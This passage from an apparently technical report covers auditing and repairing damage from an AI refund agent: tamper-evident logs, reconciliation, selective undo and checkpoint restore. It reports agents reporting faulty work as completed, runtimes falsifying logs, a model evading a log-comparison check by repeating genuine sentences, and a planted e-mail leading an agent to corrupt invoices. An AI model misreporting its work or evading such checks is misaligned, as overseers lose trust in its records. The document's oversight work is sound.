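The price of blockchain copies depends on the network and how often the recorder makes them. For 100,000 entries in batches of 100, the estimate is $6,885 on Ethereum's main network and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Batches of 10 raise the lower figure to $22.95 but, if the agent produces one entry a second, cut the time in which someone could rewrite recent entries from 100 seconds to 10. The estimates combine computing work measured on a test network with assumed fees, so the dollar amounts will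 change with the market.

### Integrity and completeness

A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since the software wrote them, and it is complete if it has an entry for every write. Hash chains and signatures protect only integrity. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, because their recorder can't detect an action that bypasses it.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that this limit is unavoidable for a log the agent's own side writes. Applied to the refund task, the argument goes like this:

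1. In one possible history, the agent makes 40 approved refunds and the runtime logs all 40.
2. In another, the agent also makes an unapproved refund, and the runtime leaves it out.
3. The log is identical in both histories, and its hashes and signatures are valid.
4. A check that reads only this log must give the same answer in both, so it can't confirm that every refund had approval.

Disproving the claim takes less evidence. It requires only one refund in the payment service's records that has no matching entry in a complete list of approvals.

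Zhao also cites an experiment from *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) in which a hash chain flagged none of 28 false records. The researchers gave aider, a coding agent, a hash chain over its own log and then made its runtime write false records. In 14 runs the runtime left out a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain could not detect these changes because the runtime computed the hashes after falsifying the content.

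The researchers also kept a second log outside the runtime. One part recorded everything that passed between the runtime and the model, and another recorded every program that started and every file that changed. They compared the two logs to find omissions, which appeared only in the outside log, and inventions, which appeared only in the runtime's log. The comparison revealed all 28 false records.

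In an earlier test, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations, but the rules fixed beforehand also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. The researchers reduced this to one by adding exceptions after reading the records. In a harder test, they fixed the rules before collecting any records. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for inventions raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. A model given the rules could still evade the comparison by repeating a genuine sentence, until the researchers changed the rules to accept each sentence only once.

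Careful reading could not replace the second log. The best model reader flagged 49% of the altered records, but also wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered ones. Human readers, who judged each record in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the unaltered ones.

Omissions also happen without an attacker. SWE-agent, another coding agent, rejects some model replies, such as those with several tool calls, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. This left gaps in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. The study covered only short programming tasks, so these rates don't carry over to refunds. But none of the 16 agent frameworks examined keeps a log that an outsider can check without trusting the runtime.

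Even when a log is complete, its operator can leave records out when responding to a request. *Notarized Agents* (2026) gives the example of an operator who returns ten records when twenty exist, and all ten pass every check. An auditor can guard against this by downloading the whole log, or by having each record sent to several independent logs.

### Where to record

Since the runtime can't vouch for its own log, the company needs a record from each point that a write has to pass.

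| Where the record is made | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime | The task, the inputs and the proposed call | Anything the runtime drops or falsifies |
| Gateway | The arguments, the permission check and refused calls | Calls that bypass the gateway, and what the service really did |
| Database | The login and the old and new values, whichever route the write took | The reason for the write, and failed attempts |
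| Payment service | The money that moved | The reason, and changes to the invoice |

Another experiment by Dai and colleagues shows why a log of messages isn't enough. They set up a runtime to change a failed test result to a pass before it reached either the model or the outside log of model traffic, so that log recorded the false result. The log of running programs had recorded the failure, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test failed. In the refund task, a gateway might likewise record a reply confirming a payment that doesn't appear in the payment service's own list.

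The refund company can therefore take the reasons from the runtime and the effects from the database and the payment service. In the database, it can use a trigger, a small program that runs automatically with every change and saves the old and new values in the same transaction. The agent's login must not have permission to turn off the trigger or edit what it saves. If the transaction rolls back, the trigger's record disappears too, so the gateway has to record failed attempts.

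All the records of one refund need a shared identifier, such as the idempotency key. A program can then match the runtime's log entries with the database changes and the payments every day, checking for refunds missing from any of the three. If the runtime's log has 40 refunds and the payment service has 41, someone has to investigate the extra one.

The agent also needs a login that nobody else uses. In a hypothetical case from Zhao, a mail gateway lists four e-mails from the agent's account, but the agent's log lists only three. A person might also have used the account, so nobody can tell who sent the fourth.

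### Secrets and erasure

A detailed log can cause harm if it contains passwords or bank details. The runtime should remove passwords and access tokens before it computes the hash, since removing them later would break the chain. In a test of *NovaFabric*, the filter removed all 14 types of planted credential and kept all nine harmless look-alikes. Seyedkazemi Ardebili had repaired the filter's rules before this result, so the result doesn't show how the filter would handle an unfamiliar type of credential.

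Customers' details are harder to handle, because the company needs them to explain a refund but may later have to erase them. *Agent Flight Recorder* allows for both by keeping only a hash of each entry's content in the chain and storing the encrypted content elsewhere.

Kodathala calls his gateway's method "crypto-erasure". When the retention period ends, the gateway empties the columns that hold the encrypted content, keeps the rows, and logs the erasure. The chain remains valid because its hashes cover a digest of the content, not the encrypted text.

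Deleting the encryption key is another method, and it also makes copies in old backups unreadable. *Agent Flight Recorder* calculates each entry's key from a batch key, and the batch key from a master secret. Deleting only the entry's key is therefore not enough, because anyone with the batch key could calculate it again. Deleting the batch key as well has the same problem if anyone still has the master secret. A separate random key for each customer would avoid this, as long as the company also deletes every backup of that key.

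A remaining hash can still identify someone if the content is easy to guess. Anyone could hash every possible account number and look for a match, so the software should add a long random value to the content before hashing and later erase that value too. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that whether deleting keys satisfies European data-protection law depends on the jurisdiction, the retention rules and what the remaining data reveal. After the erasure, the company can't use the old values to reverse the refund.

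### The logging duty in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help identify risks and major modifications, and help monitor the system in use. Separate articles require providers and the organisations that use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 12 doesn't require hash chains or other tamper evidence, and Zhao adds that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

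An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the current dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit assessment and education. The original date was 2 August 2026.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives the original date as 2 August 2027.

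An agent that only corrects double charges doesn't fit these examples, but one that also assesses customers' credit might. The logging duty doesn't override data-protection law, since the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states that EU law on personal data continues to apply.

### When logging fails

A log does not prevent wrong changes by itself. If a planted e-mail makes the agent mark all 12,000 invoices as paid, a perfect log accurately records every wrong change. The log is useful only if someone compares it with the other records and acts on the differences.

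The operator must also decide what happens when the log can't accept an entry. *NovaFabric* never lets logging delay the agent, so it drops or summarises entries when its local storage is full. That is reasonable for searches and drafts. For payments, the runtime can first save an entry with the intended call, pay only once the log has confirmed it, and then add the result. A log outage would temporarily stop refunds, but the company would have a record of every payment it attempted.

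### Reconstructing a write from the log alone

The operator runs the 40 refunds on a copy of the database with a dummy payment service, and includes one wrong refund. Someone who had no part in the run then receives the combined log and the outside hash, but has no access to the database or the agent's conversation and gets no help from the agent.

1. The investigator picks the wrong refund and several others at random. For each one, the investigator names the agent and its version, the person it acted for, the inputs, the approval, the old and new values, and the outcome of the payment.
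2. The investigator writes the commands that would restore the old invoice status and offset the ledger line. A colleague runs them on the copy and compares the result with the data from before the refund.
3. The operator edits one entry, deletes the last one and rewrites the whole chain, each on a fresh copy of the log. The check against the outside hash must fail every time, and it must pass on an untouched copy.
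4. The operator makes the runtime leave out one real refund and log another that never happened. The chain will be valid, so the daily comparison with the database and the payment service has to find both.
5. The operator erases one customer's details. The chain must still pass, and nobody should be able to recover the details from the log or its backups.

If the investigator can't answer a question in step 1, the entry is missing a field. If they need the agent's explanation to understand the refund, the log doesn't record enough about the inputs or the approval.

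## Finding and repairing damage

Even with a complete audit log, someone has to notice that the data is wrong, stop the damage from spreading and repair it. Suppose the limits described earlier were missing, and at 10:00 a planted e-mail led the refund agent to mark all 12,000 invoices as paid. Of these, 10,500 had been paid and 1,500 had not. The agent then finished its 40 refunds, and staff and other programs carried on working. At 16:00, a clerk noticed that a customer with an overdue bill appeared to owe nothing. By then, the company's systems had made another 300 writes. Each was correct given the data it used, but 18 relied on a false status.

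### How people discover silent damage

To find the damage, the company has to do what accountants call reconciliation, which means comparing its data with records the agent couldn't change, such as the bank's list of incoming payments. Asking the agent is unlikely to help, since agents often report faulty work as completed, as they did in Li's retry tests.

The quickest check is to compare totals. After the error, the database lists 12,000 paid invoices, but the bank has payments for only 10,500. A program can run this check every hour. Errors can cancel out in the totals, as in the review of an isolated copy, so the program should also match the records by invoice number. Here, that would list all 1,500 false entries.

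Some values, such as the reason for a refund, have no second record. A person can check a random sample of these against the original e-mails, though this works better for widespread errors than for rare ones. If 12.5% of 12,000 records are wrong, a sample of 20 has a 93% chance of including at least one of them. If only 12 records are wrong, the chance is about 2%, and the person would have to check about 2,650 records to raise it to 95%.

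Frequent checks also leave less to repair. If the 300 writes were spread evenly over the six hours, an hourly check would have found the error after about 50 writes, three of them based on false data.

### The order of work

1. Stop the agent and its queued actions. Ending the model's session isn't enough, because the outbox sender, scheduled jobs and helper agents may keep running. Staff also pause the programs that read the damaged table, since these would add about three more faulty writes an hour. Requests already sent may still take effect.
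2. Revoke the agent's login and every token in files it could read. Staff make the repairs with a different login.
3. Preserve the evidence. Staff copy the damaged database, the logs, the agent's conversation and memory, and the e-mails it read. They also suspend the automatic deletion of old logs and backups.
4. Find the first bad write.
5. Trace what depended on it.
6. Repair the data on an isolated copy, and then apply the reviewed changes to the live database.
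7. Check the result. Someone who didn't write the repair reruns the reconciliation and compares individual records.
8. Resume gradually, with new credentials. The agent first only reads, then makes one refund, then continues. Before the queue restarts, a clerk removes actions that no longer apply.

For step 4, the investigator can start with one invoice that is known to be wrong. The log entry for its last status change leads to the 12,000-row command, and the inputs listed there lead to the planted e-mail. The investigator then has to search further back, because an earlier session may have saved the same text in the agent's memory. If so, the first bad write is that saved note, which could be a month old.

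Without a usable log, the investigator can restore test copies from different times and count the invoices marked paid that have no recorded payment. Halving the interval each time narrows six hours to one minute in nine tests, as long as the damage persists once it begins.

### Four ways to repair the invoices

A full restore replaces the database with a backup. If the last backup ran at midnight, restoring it discards the 200 writes the company made between midnight and 10:00 as well as the 300 made after 10:00.

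Restoring to a point in time loses less data. The database keeps a backup and a continuous log of later changes. To restore the data, it loads the backup and replays the log up to a chosen moment, here 09:59. PostgreSQL's built-in version restores everything on the database server, so it also discards later changes to tables the agent never touched.

Selective undo reverses only the bad write and whatever depended on it. Compensation offsets the errors with new writes, as in a saga. It is the only option for payments that have already gone out.

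Suppose that in the 18 writes based on false data, a program recalculated 12 customer balances, clerks lifted four order blocks because the customers seemed to have paid, and software returned two incoming payments because the invoices already looked settled.

| Method | Writes lost | What a person must review |
|---|---|---|
| Full restore from midnight | 500 | All 500, to re-enter those that are still right |
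| Restore to 09:59 | 300 | All 300, for the same reason |
| Selective undo | 0 | The 4 order blocks and 2 returned payments, if software recalculates the 12 balances |
| Compensation | 0 | All 18, plus any invoice whose true status the bank records don't settle |

The company can combine these methods. It restores the 09:59 version to a separate server and uses it only to look up the old values:

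```
UPDATE invoices AS live
SET status = old.status
FROM invoices_0959 AS old
WHERE live.invoice_id = old.invoice_id
  AND live.status <> old.status
  AND live.invoice_id NOT IN
      (SELECT invoice_id FROM changed_after_error);
```

The last condition skips invoices that someone has changed since 10:00, including the 40 genuine refunds. Without it, the repair would reset those 40 invoices to "paid", and the next run might refund them again. The command should change exactly 1,500 rows. A program then recalculates the 12 balances, clerks reconsider the four order blocks, and the company asks the two customers to pay again.

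### Retro and dependency tracing

Security researchers developed this kind of tracing to repair computers after break-ins. Retro, a system from 2010, aims to leave a computer as it would have been if the attack had never happened and all the legitimate work had. Kim, Wang and colleagues, in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, explain how it works:

1. During normal use, Retro saves periodic copies of the files and records which program read or changed what, and in which order. The result is a graph of dependencies.
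2. After an attack, an administrator names the action that started it. Retro restores the files which that action changed and replaces the action with one that does nothing.
3. Retro looks for later actions whose inputs are now different, restores the files they depend on and runs them again with the corrected inputs.
4. It repeats step 3 for anything those actions influenced.

Step 3 avoids much unnecessary work by comparing the old and new inputs. Suppose an attacker adds an account to the password file and another user, Alice, logs in later. Her login reads the changed file but uses only her own entry, which is the same as before, so Retro doesn't run her login again. An earlier system, Taser, marked everything an attack had touched, and Kim and colleagues write that it wrongly rolled back hundreds or thousands of files.

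Suppose 210 of the 300 later writes used the invoice table. A trace of everything the bad command touched would flag all 210, because the command wrote to every row in the table. Comparing the status each write used with the correct one would narrow these to the 18 that used a wrong status.

A list of writes can still miss damage when an action should have happened but didn't. If the reminder program ran at noon, found no unpaid invoices and sent nothing, it left no write to trace. Retro's graph includes reads, so Retro would run that program again. The refund company has to either log which programs read the table or rerun every scheduled job from those six hours on a copy.

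Kim and colleagues tested Retro on ten attacks. Six repairs needed no help from the user, two needed confirmation that a login belonged to the attacker, and two required the user to redo some operations by hand. Recording slowed programs by 35% to 127% and produced 4 to 150 GB of logs a day. The 35% slowdown was for a website that handles paper submissions, and it disappeared when Retro had its own processor core.

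Retro can't undo an attack once the relevant logs are deleted, and it assumes the attacker hasn't altered them. When it finds an outside effect it can't offset, it pauses and consults the administrator. It also covers only one computer. *Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE*, by Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich, extends the method to several machines but describes an early prototype.

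For agents, the lineage graph in *Cordon* provides some of the same information. It defines the dependency set of an effect *s* as all the earlier events that influenced it, directly or through other events:

Dep(*s*) = {*e* : *e* ⇝\* *s*}

To trace damage, an investigator can follow the same links forward from a bad write *b*:

Affected(*b*) = {*e* : *b* ⇝\* *e*}

For the planted e-mail, this set would include the 12,000-row command and, if the company's other programs also record their reads, the 18 later writes. Cordon tracks only what passes through its own runtime, so it would not record a clerk reading the false status on a screen.

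### Rewind, repair and replay

*Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes a method, built for an e-mail server, that restores the whole system and then recovers the lost work. Suppose an administrator misconfigures a spam filter and the server discards genuine messages. The administrator returns the system to its earlier state (rewind), corrects the filter (repair) and has the software process the incoming mail and the users' actions again (replay).

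Rewinding copies back the old data without trying to work out what went wrong, so no unknown damage can survive in the part it restores. Replay can't copy back the later data, because that would also bring back the damage. Instead, the software records each user's request, such as deleting a particular message, and carries it out again on the repaired system.

Replay can change what people have already seen. A message that a user read yesterday may disappear because the corrected filter now rejects it. The software has to detect such cases and compensate, for instance by explaining the change to the user.

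The refund company could restore the 09:59 version and replay the 300 requests with payments and e-mails switched off. It should replay the saved tool calls rather than ask the models to redo the work, because a model may choose different actions the second time. A clerk would still have to handle the four order blocks, because replaying the request to lift a block would repeat a decision that somebody made for a false reason.

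Replay covers only requests that went through the recording software. Kim and colleagues point out that an attacker can bypass that software by logging in by another route, and an agent with a direct database login could bypass it too.

### AgentRewind

Newer systems let an agent go back during its own task. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, save a checkpoint each time the model makes a decision:

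*d*ₜ = (*c*ₜ, *s*ₜ)

Here *c*ₜ is the agent's context (the text the model has received so far) and *s*ₜ is the state of the files in its working folder. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what failed. The software restores both the files and the context, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

In one test, an agent had to repair a program library and catalogue a set of image files, six of which were deliberately faulty and had to stay that way. It ran the cataloguing tool with a wrong setting, which overwrote all six. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before the catalogue step, recovered the six files, kept its finished repairs and completed the task. An agent without AgentRewind created new faulty files, but they didn't match the originals. Another agent started from scratch after every failure and never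 met all the requirements in 26 restarts.

The researchers ran 82 engineering tasks with GPT-5.4 and then removed parts of the system one at a time:

| What happens after a failure | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The agent continues from where it is | 62.2% |
| Files and context go back, and the agent gets its note | 87.8% |
| Only the context goes back, with the note | 43.9% |
| Only the files go back, with the note | 65.9% |
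| Files and context go back, without the note | 51.2% |

Restoring the agent's context without restoring the files was worse than restoring neither, because the agent then worked from a description that no longer matched the files.

AgentRewind also completed 15 of 50 tasks when it took over after ordinary attempts had failed, compared with 4 for an agent that continued from the same point. The gain was much smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, where success rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. The 82 tasks come from the researchers' own benchmark, which favours a system that can return to an earlier state because it includes many operations that ordinary tools can't reverse.

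In the 82-task benchmark, the agent also received an automated message after each failed submission identifying the requirement it had missed, but silent damage produces no such message. AgentRewind restores only the working folder, so it can't undo a payment or a change on a remote server.

### An agent that has forgotten its own actions

After a restore, an agent may repeat actions that have already taken effect in outside systems. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, tested this with a coding agent and a simulated bank that rejects any transfer with a reference number it has seen before. After the agent completed a transfer, they restored it to an earlier checkpoint. In all ten trials, the agent made the transfer again with a new reference number, so the bank accepted it. Ten runs without a restore produced no duplicate transfers.

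Restoring a database can have the same effect. If the refund company restores its live database to 09:59, the records of the 40 refunds disappear, although the customers have the money. The outbox table also reverts, which removes the idempotency keys that would have identified a repeat. If the agent runs again, it will find 40 double charges, create new keys and pay out another $1,000. Before anyone restarts the agent, staff have to download the payments made since 09:59 from the payment service and re-enter them in the database with their original keys.

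Saving checkpoints at a different moment doesn't solve this. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) built 96 workflows with payments, messages and changes to online resources, and interrupted each one between the action and the checkpoint. Recovery failed in 90 workflows when the action came first, typically because the agent repeated it, and in 93 when the checkpoint came first, typically because the agent skipped an action that had never happened. They conclude that recovery needs support from outside the checkpoint, such as idempotency keys or a lasting record of effects.

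ACRFence is a design for software that would log every irreversible action and, after a restore, have a model compare each new call with the log. If the agent requested the same transfer under a new reference, the software would return the old result without paying again. If the recipient had changed, it would block the call until someone confirmed that the action was new. Zheng and colleagues haven't built it yet, and they acknowledge that the model could make mistakes when comparing calls.

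### An agent that still has the bad information

The opposite problem arises when staff repair the data but not the agent's memory. The planted e-mail is still in the mailbox, and the agent's notes may include an instruction to mark invoices as paid, so the next run can repeat the error on the repaired table.

An agent can also retain a conclusion that no longer fits the data. Suppose it fixes a file, tests it and records that the tests passed. If a restore brings back the old file but keeps the conversation, the agent may release the untested version. Wu and colleagues restored a random checkpoint in 694 runs of Hermes and Cline, two agents that can restore files separately from all or part of the conversation. In 489 of those runs, the restored parts came from different moments in a way that could affect the task. The study counted these inconsistencies and did not measure actual harm,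 but the result supports restoring files and conversation together wherever the software allows it.

*Always-On Agents* explains that deleting a harmful note must extend to summaries, cached prompts, embeddings (the numerical versions of a text that memory systems search) and any other records made from it. Some memory systems only lower the rank of old notes, so the right query can still retrieve them. The survey also recommends linking every action to the records that justified it. Staff could then list all the decisions based on a harmful note, including those from earlier weeks.

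Erasing the agent's whole memory would also remove useful information. In Zhuang and colleagues' test, the agent did much worse without a note about its failed attempt. The company can replace the poisoned note with a short account based on the audit log, such as "On 5 October, a planted e-mail led to false invoice statuses. E-mails can't authorise status changes." The new note shouldn't quote the planted text, because a later session might follow it.

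### Targets for data loss and recovery time

Engineers usually set two limits before anything goes wrong. The recovery point objective is the most recent work, measured in time, that the company can afford to lose. The recovery time objective is how long the service can be down. For agents, it makes sense to add targets for detection and for stopping queued actions. The refund company might choose these:

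| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| From the bad write to its discovery | 1 hour |
| From discovery until every queued action has stopped | 10 minutes |
| Recent invoice changes lost in a restore | 5 minutes |
| Payment records lost | None |
| From discovery until refunds resume | 4 hours |
| How far back logs and backups reach | 60 days |

A nightly backup alone can't meet the five-minute target, so the company has to store database changes continuously. The payment target requires a second record outside the database, such as the payment service's own list. The last target depends on the slowest check, because seven days of history won't reach back far enough if some errors only show up in a monthly reconciliation.

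### A timed restore drill

The company can test whether it meets these targets by practising repairs on a copy of the database with dummy payment and mail services. The people doing the repair shouldn't know beforehand when the error will occur or which table it will affect.

1. A script makes two identical copies. On one, it runs the 12,000-row update, and on both it then processes the same 300 requests, including the 40 refunds. The undamaged copy later provides the correct answer.
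2. The script also saves a harmless version of the planted instruction in the agent's memory and leaves a few payments in the queue.
3. The clock starts with the bad update. An observer records when the team notices the error, when the last queued action stops, when the team identifies the first bad write, and when refunds resume.
4. The team carries out the repair using only the backups, logs and passwords that it would have in a real emergency. The agent's login and the main administrator's account don't work.
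5. The script compares the repaired copy with the undamaged one, record by record. The only differences should be those on the team's list of cases that it couldn't reverse, such as the two returned payments.
6. The agent runs the refund task again. The dummy payment service should receive no second payment for any of the 40 charges, and the invoice table should stay correct.

The team should repeat the drill with a full restore, even if it expects to use selective undo, because an error may also destroy the log that selective undo needs. It should also test an error that began a month earlier, because a backup that already contains the damage is of little use, however quickly it loads.
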